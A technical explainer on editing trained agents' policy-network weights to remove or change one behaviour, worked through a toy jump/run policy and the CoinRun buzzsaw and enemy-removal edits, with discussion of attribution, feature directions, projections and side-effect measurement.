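# Editing the weights of a trained agent to change its behaviour in a chosen way

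## What a weight edit is and what would make it precise

A weight edit is a direct and lasting change to chosen numbers inside a trained neural network, made without further training. The networks here are policy networks, which turn what an agent observes into a choice of action. The agent may be a video-game player, a simulated moon lander or a robot arm. The numbers, called weights, determine how the network behaves, so changing the right ones should change the behaviour. People who edit weights usually want to remove, redirect, add or repair one behaviour and leave everything else as it was.

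In 2020, a team edited by hand the weights of an agent that played the platform game CoinRun, so that it responded far less to chosen hazards. The recent wave began on 2 November 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, could read another network's weights and rewrite them without gradients or training loops. Hsu and Yen (2026), in *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station*, list the reports that followed within days, on topics including robot policies and two-player games. Most of this evidence is therefore about a month old. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorted the results in *Sparks* by strength and judged its repair of a failing car controller solidly measured, but noted that this was one edit on one task.

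### From observation to action

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a teaching guide to the field, describes an agent that receives an observation at each step, takes an action, and collects a reward, a number that measures how good the state of the world is. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation, and in the agents discussed here it is a neural network.

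Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained small networks for four Atari games. Each observation is the 128 numbers in the console's memory. These feed a layer of 64 units, which feeds a second layer of 64, which feeds 18 outputs, one for each joystick action. Every unit multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and (in the two hidden layers) squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with every observation, while weights and biases stay fixed. If biases count as weights, as they do in Kundu's figures, each network has 13,586 weights, with 8,256 going into the first hidden layer, 4,160 into the second and 1,170 into the outputs.

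The 18 outputs are logits, which are raw scores for the actions. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. The agent draws its next action from those probabilities or, in many tests, takes the action with the highest logit. Robot policies often output movements as continuous numbers instead of scores for a list of actions, and an edit shows up as a different movement.

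Most of the game-playing agents in this literature got their weights through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and adjusting the weights by gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that most improves a target score. It also trains a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onward. If an action turns out better than that estimate, the gradient step makes the action more likely next time, and PPO removes the incentive to move its probability far from the old value in one round. After training, the logits alone determine the action. Because PPO doesn't assign particular weights to particular behaviours, anyone who wants to edit one behaviour has to find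 out afterwards which weights produce it.

### A policy small enough to work by hand

Suppose an agent can only jump or run, and its observation is a single number h, which is 1 when a hazard lies ahead and 0 when the way is clear. Its network has no hidden layers:

jump logit = 3h

run logit = 1 − h

With two actions, softmax reduces to P(jump) = 1 / (1 + e^(run logit − jump logit)). The agent jumps with probability 0.95 when there is a hazard (jump logit 3, run logit 0) and 0.27 when there is none (jump logit 0, run logit 1).

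The obvious way to make the agent ignore the hazard is to set the 3 in the jump logit to zero. Both logits are then 0 when the hazard appears, and the agent jumps with probability 0.50. This is a large drop, but it is well above the 0.27 for when there is no hazard, because the hazard still lowers the run logit from 1 to 0. This is an example of redundancy, where the same information reaches the output by several routes, so cutting one leaves the others. Setting the −1 in the run logit to zero as well lowers the probability to 0.27, and the hazard then has no effect on how often the agent jumps.

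| Change to the weights | P(jump), hazard | P(jump), no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Jump weight 3 set to 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Run weight −1 set to 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Both set to 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Run constant raised from 1 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The target effect is the size of the change in the hazard column. Any change in the last column is a side effect, a change to behaviour that the edit was meant to leave alone. Removing the 3 and raising the run constant to 4 have exactly the same target effect, but raising the constant also nearly stops the agent jumping anywhere. This is because the 3 multiplies h and so has no effect when h is 0, while the constant acts at every step.

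Removing the weight of −1 alone lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.88. Removing it after the weight of 3 lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27, a drop more than three times as large. Someone who ranked the weights by removing them one at a time would therefore put the −1 near the bottom of the list and miss the backup route.

### Weight edits, activation edits and fine-tuning

An activation edit could also make this agent ignore the hazard. It changes values inside the network while it runs and leaves the stored weights as they were. For this agent, it would overwrite h with 0 at every step before the logits use it. The jump probability would fall to 0.27, since both routes start from the same value, and return to 0.95 as soon as the overwriting stopped. An activation edit therefore needs extra code running beside the policy for as long as the effect is wanted. A weight edit needs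 no extra code because the change is saved in the weights file and is copied with it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model with 27 billion weights edits itself, and the edited model needs no new prompt and no extra computation per answer.

Fine-tuning also changes the stored weights, but it does so by resuming gradient training on examples a person chooses. The gradient determines which weights move. The simplest version is a single step of size one that makes running more likely when h is 1. The toy policy has four adjustable numbers, counting a constant of zero in the jump logit, and the step moves each of them by 0.95. The chance of jumping at a hazard falls from 0.95 to 0.31. The chance of jumping where there is no hazard also falls, from 0.27 to 0.05, although the training example didn't involve that situation. Adding hazard-free examples could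 keep the second probability from changing, but this protection would depend on which situations the examples cover.

In practice, separating weight editing from training requires rules. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, had GPT-6 Astra edit a robot policy that had learned by imitating demonstrations. They forbade gradient updates, training loops and any repeated fitting to an error score, and they allowed only the values of existing weights to change. They let GPT-6 Astra test its edits in simulation, in up to 50 batches per session. Editing "without training" can therefore still involve feedback, and an editor that tries many changes and keeps the best is searching, though it uses far fewer resources than PPO. Hsu and Yen's work is the extreme case, closer to writing a policy than to editing one. In one of their runs, on simulated drones that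 serve as mobile-phone base stations, a language model made 70 attempts at writing a drone's policy, setting every weight afresh each time, and the drones adopted 23 of them.

### Three tests of precision

In the rest of this report, an edit is precise if the target behaviour changes by the amount the editor intended, other behaviour stays the same, and the editor predicted both results before running the edited policy.

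The toy agent shows that an edit can meet one of these conditions and fail others. Suppose the editor wants the agent to be fully indifferent to the hazard, which means a jump probability of 0.27, but cuts only the 3 because they overlooked the −1. They forecast 0.27, but the measured probability is 0.50. The edit has no side effect, because behaviour without the hazard is unchanged, but it misses its target and the forecast was wrong. An editor who had read both logits would have forecast 0.50 for this edit and known to make the second cut.

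It is useful to forecast an edit's effect beforehand, even if the edited agent goes on to do the right thing in a thousand test episodes. An editor who tries enough changes will eventually find one that looks good on those episodes, partly by luck. Test episodes also only sample the situations an agent can meet, whereas a correct account of why an edit works also covers situations nobody tested.

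A result from Zhang and colleagues meets part of this standard. Their robot policy could turn on a stove when told to in familiar words, but picked up a plate when the instruction was "activate the cooking appliances heat source". The policy stores each word, or piece of a word, as a row of 2,048 numbers in a large table. The language model's most successful edit changed 65 of the 257,152 rows, moving the numbers for unfamiliar words closer to those for familiar ones. On 335 test instructions that contained an edited word, the success rate rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. No outcome changed on the 430 instructions that contained no edited words.

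The zero could have been predicted without the test. If an instruction contains none of the 65 entries, the policy receives the same numbers as before, so with the same images and the same random noise it must produce the same movement. In the same way, the toy agent's weight of 3 has no effect when h is 0. The size of the gain, however, could only be found by running the robot. Instructions that contain an edited word can also get worse. Of those 335, the edit fixed 48 that had failed and broke four that had worked.

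Few edits come with a guarantee of this kind. In a network like Kundu's, a hidden unit's activation is almost never exactly zero, so changing one of its outgoing weights alters the logits slightly at nearly every step. Determining whether this ever matters requires measurement or a proof about the particular network.

### Why an "individual weight" is seldom one number

A single number had a clear meaning in the toy policy, but individual weights in real networks rarely do. Each weight in the middle layer of Kundu's Atari policy is one of 64 incoming weights for one of 64 units, and changing it alone will usually have almost no effect. In practice, people edit groups of related weights.

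The simplest group is a slice, such as a row of a table or all the weights leaving one unit. Each of the 65 word vectors in the robot edit is a slice, and together they contain 132,768 changed numbers, less than 0.004% of the policy. An editor may also rewrite both the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden unit, so that the unit computes something new.

The remaining case is a feature direction, which is a combination of units that together represent one piece of information. Networks often spread information over several units in this way. Suppose a hazard raises one unit by 0.6 and another by 0.8. Neither unit represents the hazard alone, but the combination (0.6, 0.8) does. If the next layer weights these units by 2 and 1, the hazard adds 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 to the total. To cancel only that contribution, the editor replaces the weights with 0.8 and −0.6. The hazard now contributes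 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, while a pattern at right angles to it, such as (0.8, −0.6), still contributes 1. Removing this one direction changes both weights, and in a wide layer it can change all of them. Takehi and colleagues reported an edit to a small language model in which GPT-6 Astra subtracted a single direction from parts of two layers, changing 131,072 numbers.

The number of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to how delicate an edit is. The size of the changes relative to the existing weights can be a better guide. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes two changes to a robot policy, both calculated by formula from the same six recorded decisions. The typical change was about 2% of the size of the existing weights in the layers that process images and language, and 99% in the layers that produce movement.

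An edit that changes only a few weights can still replace a whole policy if it changes them by enough. Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to repair a PPO-trained policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. All five edits worked in at least 99.9% of episodes, and the median edit changed only 5.8% of the weights. But every edit set a weight on the car's velocity to 1,000 or more. Four of the five also disconnected 63 of the 64 units in the last hidden layer from the output, so a textbook rule written into the remaining unit controlled the car.

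## Finding the weights that carry a behaviour

Jacob Hilton's team, which edited the CoinRun agent in 2020, also published a detailed account of how they found the weights to change. They searched the network's activations for directions that tracked objects in the game and worked out what each direction detected before turning to the weights.

### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the single coin at the far right. Obstacles include stationary buzzsaws and enemies that move left and right, and hitting any obstacle kills the character at once. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so designers can train an agent on as many different levels as they like.

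Hilton's team trained their agent with PPO for about two billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. At each step the agent receives one 64 × 64 colour image. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner show how fast the character is moving. The network begins with five convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image and produce channels, or maps of where particular patterns appear. The first layer has 16 channels and the others have 32 each. Three ordinary layers follow, and the last of them outputs the value estimate and nine logits, one for each action. Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of reaching the coin, reduced slightly for each step it will take.

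The team concentrated on the third convolutional layer, called 2b, because they found features in the others much harder to interpret. This was partly a result of their reducing a standard architecture from 12 convolutional layers to 5. Of all their changes, this one seemed to matter most, because it left the object detectors in a single layer instead of spread across several.

### Measuring which activations matter

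Attribution divides the credit for a network's output among its activations. Here, a is the list of activations in layer 2b, and F(a) is the value estimate that the later layers compute from them. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which is how much the estimate would change per unit change in that activation. This method fails when the estimate has levelled off. For example, two activations might both respond to a coin, with F equal to their sum, capped at 1. If both activations equal 1, a small change in either doesn't change F, so the method gives neither any credit, even though together they raised the estimate from 0 to 1.

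Hilton's team used integrated gradients, which fixes this by averaging the gradient as the whole layer rises from zero to its actual values:

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

Here α scales all the activations together, and the team approximated the integral using the gradient at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the example, the gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each activation gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions always add up to F(a) − F(0), which here is 1. An attribution is positive for something that raises the estimated chance of success, such as a coin, and negative for something that lowers it.

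### Grouping the attributions and naming the groups

This gives a number for every channel at every position in every image, which is far too many to inspect. The team sampled a few thousand observations and put their attributions in a table M, with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each of the 32 channels. Because attributions can be negative, they split each row into its positive part and the size of its negative part, so that (0.3, −0.2) became (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2). They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates M as the product of two smaller non-negative tables, W and H. Each row of H is a feature direction, a fixed mix of channels, and W records how strongly each direction appears at each position. The resulting directions were mostly close to single channels.

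To name a direction, they collected the image patches where it responded most strongly and labelled it by hand. They had also tried generating images that activate a channel as strongly as possible. This method works well on photograph classifiers, but on this network it produced featureless clouds of colour.

The same factorisation works on raw activations, but it picks out less useful features. The first four directions from activations detected short left-facing walls, the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen, long left-facing walls, and the left ends of platforms. Reducing the attributions to four directions gave the team buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. An activation shows only that a channel is responding to something, while an attribution also depends on whether the response affects the output, which someone who wants to change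 behaviour needs to know.

Recent work on language models supports this choice. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. They set single features to zero and tested two ways of predicting the effect. Predictions from gradients got the direction of the change right in 91–97% of cases where there was any change. Predictions from how each feature's activation varied with the output on ordinary text were right in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance. They also proved that such observations generally can't determine an edit's effect, because two networks can agree on all the activations that ordinary inputs produce and still respond differently when an edit produces new ones. *SAEs Are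 Good for Steering* (2025) similarly reports that features that affect the output are much better for steering a model than features that merely respond to relevant input.

A sound method of locating information may still be a poor guide to where an edit will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested causal tracing, which corrupts a language model's input and then restores internal values one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in the edit's success. Those edits mostly concerned stored facts. Removing a game agent's response to an object may be easier, since the editor only has to stop a signal that already affects the output. Even so, the finding is a good reason to test a location by editing it.

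### Where the labels mislead

One of the CoinRun directions was labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all its example patches contained buzzsaws. Hilton later pointed out, in a comment on a post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, that the feature is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The examples didn't show this because they include only the strongest responses. If a feature responds a little more strongly to platforms with buzzsaws than to bare ones, buzzsaws will appear in every patch. Deleting the feature to make the agent ignore buzzsaws could also disturb how the agent handles platforms. The coin feature has a similar flaw, as it also responds to the velocity square when the character is running right at full speed.

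In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent can succeed by running right. jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin elsewhere and found that their own agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Hilton's published agent did the same, even though the attributions had given coins a positive effect on its value estimate. When they repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, no direction clearly represented coins. Hilton replied that their test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the velocity squares. jbkjr and Langosco had also chosen the directions from the altered levels, so the original coin direction might still have existed but been too weak to be selected.

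The agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions, so integrated gradients can attribute much of the estimate to a feature that has little influence on where the agent goes. The method works equally well on an action logit, which is a more direct measure for someone editing the agent's behaviour.

Some attributions also had the wrong sign. In one image the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The team's best guess was that correlated objects caused this. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and both a coin and a long wall always appear there. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks give the same estimate on every normal level. But removing the coin's contribution lowers the estimate by 1 point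 in the first network and by 3 in the second, which leaves the second estimate lower than it was before the end came into view.

### Varied training makes features easier to find

The team found hardly any interpretable features in an agent trained on only 100 fixed levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. From this the team formed their diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun varies the positions of objects, which layer 2b detects, but it has only a handful of low-level visual patterns, and the network seemed to have memorised the colours that identify them.

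To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then independently judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (mean of two agents) | Features judged interpretable (mean) | Lowest and highest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75%, 52.5% |
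| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25%, 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70%, 96.25% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so poor play does not explain why some had uninterpretable features. The trend is large, but the scores are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers scored the features without being told how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which biases the results towards showing one. The team described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

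*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a later maze agent, trained with PPO on unlimited levels of the game Heist. It uses a similar network with five convolutional layers, and must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The later convolutional layers mostly used the same channels for all four objects and distinguished them by how strongly those channels were active, although varied levels and few layers might have been expected to produce a channel for each object. Sparse autoencoders didn't separate the objects either. A simple classifier reading the fourth convolutional layer could identify the current target 99.3% of the time, so the information was present, but not in a form that an editor could remove one channel at a time. The hypothesis may still hold, because the order of the keys never varied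 in training, but varied levels clearly don't guarantee one channel per object. Other researchers did find channels devoted to the goal in an agent trained to find only one.

### From a feature to its weights

The weights that pass on a feature direction are those that multiply it in the next layer. In the CoinRun network, the layer after 2b has 25,600 weights (a 5 × 5 grid for each pairing of 32 input and 32 output channels). If a feature is a single channel, 800 of these weights multiply it. Hilton's team checked two of their feature labels by editing these weights and then counting what killed the agent. *SALVE* (2025) follows the same sequence with sparse-autoencoder features, checking each with visualisations before permanently editing the weights.

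Knowing what the channels represent can also make the weights between them interpretable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that store planned routes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the route channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Overwriting the channels for the agent's own movement forced it to make a different move 53.2% of the time. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to read the agent's plan from its activations, and overwriting the directions those classifiers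 used worked only 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the classifiers relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Labelling the channels revealed that certain weights extend a planned route one square at a time. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they connected a box to its target. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve one 40 × 40 puzzle that it had failed. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows that the plan gets stuck in a loop at that value.

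The search can also start from the weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) split a language model's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They looked only for components that matter on two common lines of Python, `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`, and found 248 in a model with 85 million weights. Deleting the components specific to either line stopped the model from completing that line and left its output on other text almost unchanged. Swapping the outputs of two pairs of components made the model complete each line with the other library's short name.

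They warn that when several routes produce the same behaviour, the method may recover only some of them, because those are enough to reproduce it. An editor would then miss a backup route like the −1 in the toy policy. All these methods involve running the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) instead gives a language model only the weights, written out as text.

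### Training a network in separable parts

Someone who controls an agent's training can try to make the weights behind a behaviour easier to find. In *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained a PPO agent to cross a small grid to a goal square while avoiding moving balls. Its inputs were the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and to each ball.

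According to the project page, the researchers gave every unit a position in space and added a penalty on each weight to the training objective, proportional to the distance between the two units it connects. During training they also swapped the positions of units whenever this lowered the total penalty. Long connections survive only if they improve the agent's play enough to outweigh their penalty, and units that work together end up side by side. In this game the network split into two parallel modules, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical.

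They found the modules automatically from the network's adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units is connected. Its second eigenvector gives every unit a number, and closely connected units get similar numbers. For example, four units in a row might have connections of strength 1 between A and B and between C and D, but only 0.1 between B and C. The second eigenvector is then roughly (1, 0.95, −0.95, −1), so the signs alone separate A and B from C and D.

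To confirm what each module did, they overwrote all its weights with −5 and ran the agent. With one module overwritten, the agent no longer moved up or down, but it still moved left and right towards the goal and avoided the balls. With the other overwritten, it no longer moved left or right but still moved up and down. This is stronger evidence than a label based on example images, because each change removed one ability and left the other working.

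*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a later paper by the same team, argues that explaining a network neuron by neuron scales poorly to large models, and that modules are a better unit. But a module can be too coarse for editing. Overwriting one in the grid game removes half of the agent's movements, while the CoinRun team wanted to remove the response to a single kind of obstacle. The grid game was also easy to divide into modules because its inputs already separate horizontal and vertical distances. And the penalty must be applied during training, so it can't be used on a policy that someone else has already trained.

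## Removing one response from a game-playing agent

Once Hilton's team knew which direction in layer 2b tracked a hazard, they could edit the weights so that the next layer no longer responded to it. They made two edits, each starting from the same trained agent. One was meant to stop the agent from detecting buzzsaws, and the other to stop it from detecting enemies moving left. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, had developed the method. Once the direction is known, the edit takes only matrix arithmetic, without gradients or further play.

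### Projecting out a direction

Let v be the feature direction, a list of 32 numbers with one for each channel in layer 2b. The edit uses the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged, vvᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in v, and |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v. Multiplying a list of activations by P subtracts the part along v and keeps the part at right angles to v.

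The next layer's weights form a kernel with 25 grid positions. Each position holds a table K, with a row for each input channel and a column for each output channel. The edit replaces each K with PK. A row of activations a that used to contribute aK to the next layer now contributes aPK, the same result as removing the v component from a and then applying the old weights. Because the kernel slides over the whole image, the edit works wherever the buzzsaw appears on the screen.

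Suppose a smaller case has three input channels and two outputs, A and B, and a buzzsaw's direction is v = (1, 7, 0), which is mostly channel 2. Then |v|² is 50, and P has the rows (0.98, −0.14, 0), (−0.14, 0.02, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Weights from channels 1, 2, 3 | Original | After projection | Channel 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7, −0.1, 3 | 1, 0, 3 |
| To output B | 2, −1, 1 | 2.1, −0.3, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |

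A buzzsaw that produces the activations (1, 7, 0) adds 15 to output A and −5 to output B before the projection, and nothing to either after it. Setting channel 2's weights to zero is simpler, but the buzzsaw still adds 1 to A and 2 to B through channel 1.

The projection can also weaken the effect of objects that have nothing to do with buzzsaws. For example, an object that activates only channel 1, at strength 1, used to add 1 to output A and now adds 0.7. Any feature that isn't at right angles to v loses part of its effect.

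Both differences shrink as v gets closer to one-hot (having a single non-zero entry). If v were (0, 1, 0), P would be the identity matrix with its middle 1 replaced by 0, and the two edits would be identical. The CoinRun directions were close to one-hot, so each edit roughly amounted to zeroing the 800 weights applied to one channel.

Near-one-hot directions also avoid a complication caused by the pooling step between layer 2b and the edited kernel. This step combines each 2 × 2 block of a channel into one number, treating every channel separately. Deleting a whole channel therefore has the same effect before pooling as after it, which isn't generally true of deleting a mixture of channels.

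The same projection is still used in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, where the model had a helper function that computes W − αuuᵀW. Here W is a weight matrix and u is a direction of length one. Setting α to 1 gives the CoinRun projection, and smaller values only weaken the direction. In the three-channel example, α = 0.5 would halve the buzzsaw's effect on output A from 15 to 7.5. The helper limits what a layer writes along the direction, whereas the CoinRun edit limits what the next layer reads.

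### What killed the edited agents

The team ran the original agent and both edited agents on 10,000 levels each and recorded what the character hit whenever it failed. A fatal collision ends the level under the rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, so each failed level counts once and 0.01% is one level. The last column presumably includes falls into lava and levels that reached the 1,000-step limit.

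| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Deaths from the targeted hazard rose from 37 to 1,276 after the buzzsaw edit and from 16 to 469 after the enemy edit. These increases are good evidence that the team labelled the two directions correctly. They also settle the doubt about choosing directions by their effect on the value estimate, because they show that the agent's actions depended on these directions too. The same convolutional layers feed both the value estimate and the action logits.

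The team reported "no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities", and the results for the buzzsaw edit support this. Failures from all other causes fell from 36 to 29, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time if the edit had no effect on them.

The results are biased slightly in the edited agent's favour, because a character that dies on a buzzsaw can't die on an enemy later in the level. But only about 13% of levels ended on a buzzsaw, so if the edit had no side effects, the expected number of other failures would still be between 31 and 36.

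The test counted so few failures that it could have missed a small side effect. If the two sets of levels are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two failure rates runs from about 0.5 to 1.35. The edit could therefore have made other failures about a third more common, or roughly one extra failure in every 800 levels. It might also have made the agent worse at judging platforms, since at least one of the network's buzzsaw features responds to them too. That would probably have caused more falls, but failures in the last column went from eight to five.

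These counts measure only whether the agent survives and finishes. An edited agent that hesitated more, or jumped at different moments, would get the same score as long as it reached the coin. The results therefore don't show that the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

### The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies

As written, the team's statement is wrong about the enemy edit. Deaths from buzzsaws and other causes barely changed, but deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97, about eightfold. If the edit had no effect on these collisions, each of the 109 deaths would be equally likely to have happened to the original or the edited agent. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, so chance can't explain the increase.

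The team's only comment is that moving enemies can change direction. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a later version of CoinRun, describes enemies that "pace back and forth". An agent that can't see a left-moving enemy may walk or jump into its path, and if the enemy turns just before they touch, the death is counted as one caused by a right-moving enemy. On this account, the extra deaths are part of the target effect but are misclassified.

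The edit added 453 deaths from left-moving enemies and 85 from right-moving ones. If enemies turning around explains all 85, then about one in six of the extra deaths happened after the enemy had turned. That is plausible for enemies that pace back and forth, but the published counts don't show whether it happened.

The other possibility is that the extra deaths are a true side effect of the edit, caused by overlap between features. If the direction for left-moving enemies has a small component along a channel that also helps detect right-moving ones, the projection weakens detection of both, as it weakened channel 1 in the three-channel example.

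If turning is the cause, nearly all the extra collisions should involve an enemy that was moving left a moment earlier. If the features overlap, the agent should also run into enemies that had been moving right the whole time they were on screen. The team published the weights of the edited agents, so anyone could test the two explanations by recording each enemy's movements before a fatal collision. Until someone does, it is safest to say only that the edit made the agent worse at avoiding enemies, mainly those moving left.

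### How blind the agent became

A failure rate of 12.76% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent that cannot see buzzsaws at all would fail. Such an agent would not fail every level, because some levels have no buzzsaw in the character's way and a character that jumps often will clear some buzzsaws by luck. The team measured this upper limit on the failure rate by making the buzzsaws invisible but still deadly. The original agent then died on a buzzsaw in 32.20% of 10,000 levels.

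After subtracting the 0.37% of levels that the original agent loses to visible buzzsaws, the edit's share of full blindness is

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 0.39

The edit produced about 39% of the effect of full blindness to buzzsaws, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The original agent was so good at avoiding buzzsaws that even this partial loss of its response raised buzzsaw deaths 34-fold. Without the invisible-buzzsaw test, that rise might have suggested that the agent had lost nearly all of its response.

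The 39% figure is a share of failed levels, and the share of individual buzzsaws that the agent fails to avoid may be lower. Suppose every level contained two buzzsaws, and a blind agent hit each with probability 0.5 while an edited agent hit each with probability 0.2. The blind agent would fail 75% of levels and the edited agent 36%. The edited agent would seem 48% blind (36/75) if we counted levels, but 40% blind (0.2/0.5) if we counted buzzsaws. The two differ because an agent can fail a level only once, even if it would have hit both buzzsaws.

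The team ran no matching test with invisible enemies, so the results don't show whether the enemy edit, after which the agent failed 4.69% of the time, removed most of the agent's response to enemies or a small part of it.

### Where the remaining information travels

The edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws that it would have hit if they had been invisible, so some information from the buzzsaws' pixels was still reaching its action logits. The team concluded that the network has ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature they removed.

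The network's design limits where those other ways can be. Many image networks have shortcut connections that carry information around a layer, but the team had taken these out of theirs. The agent also has no memory, so it can't use information about a buzzsaw from an earlier image. All its information about a buzzsaw must therefore pass through the 32 channels of layer 2b and then through the edited kernel. The projection removed one direction and left 31, so the other ways must use those.

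One candidate appears in the team's list of features. When they grouped the raw activations of layer 2b into 16 directions, they labelled one "buzzsaw obstacle" and another "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". If the agent uses both to avoid buzzsaws, removing one would leave the other working, much as cutting the weight of 3 in the toy policy left the −1 in place. The information could also be spread over many directions that each mainly do something else.

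The team briefly tried repeating the procedure. Each further round has to remove a new direction, because the component along v is already gone. They reached around 50% blindness by the invisible-buzzsaw measure, and could go no further without harming the agent's other abilities. This may be because the remaining buzzsaw information shares its directions with platforms or other objects. The attempt was brief, though, and a more careful choice of directions might do better.

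Not every agent has backup routes like these. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that play the table-tennis game Pong. In some of them, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights during training. In many of the agents, only a few units in a later layer were active, and in one case only one was. The inactive units carried no useful information, and removing the active ones always cut the Pong score to −21, which means the agent lost every point.

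If the same few units carry all the information a game-playing agent uses, an edit that completely removes one response also removes everything else. In the CoinRun network, by contrast, the features were separate enough for the team to weaken one response and spare the others, but the information about buzzsaws was spread too widely for one cut to remove it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent that also represents its goal redundantly.

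By the three tests of precision, the buzzsaw edit did well on side effects but poorly on its target, because it was meant to blind the agent to buzzsaws and the agent kept most of its response to them. The team correctly predicted both times which hazard would start killing the agent. They didn't predict how often this would happen, which would have required knowing how much the agent relied on the routes they hadn't found.

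### Whether removal can improve an agent

Both edits made a good agent worse, which was all the team needed to check their labels. One of their open questions was "Can we actually improve models by model editing, rather than merely degrading them?"

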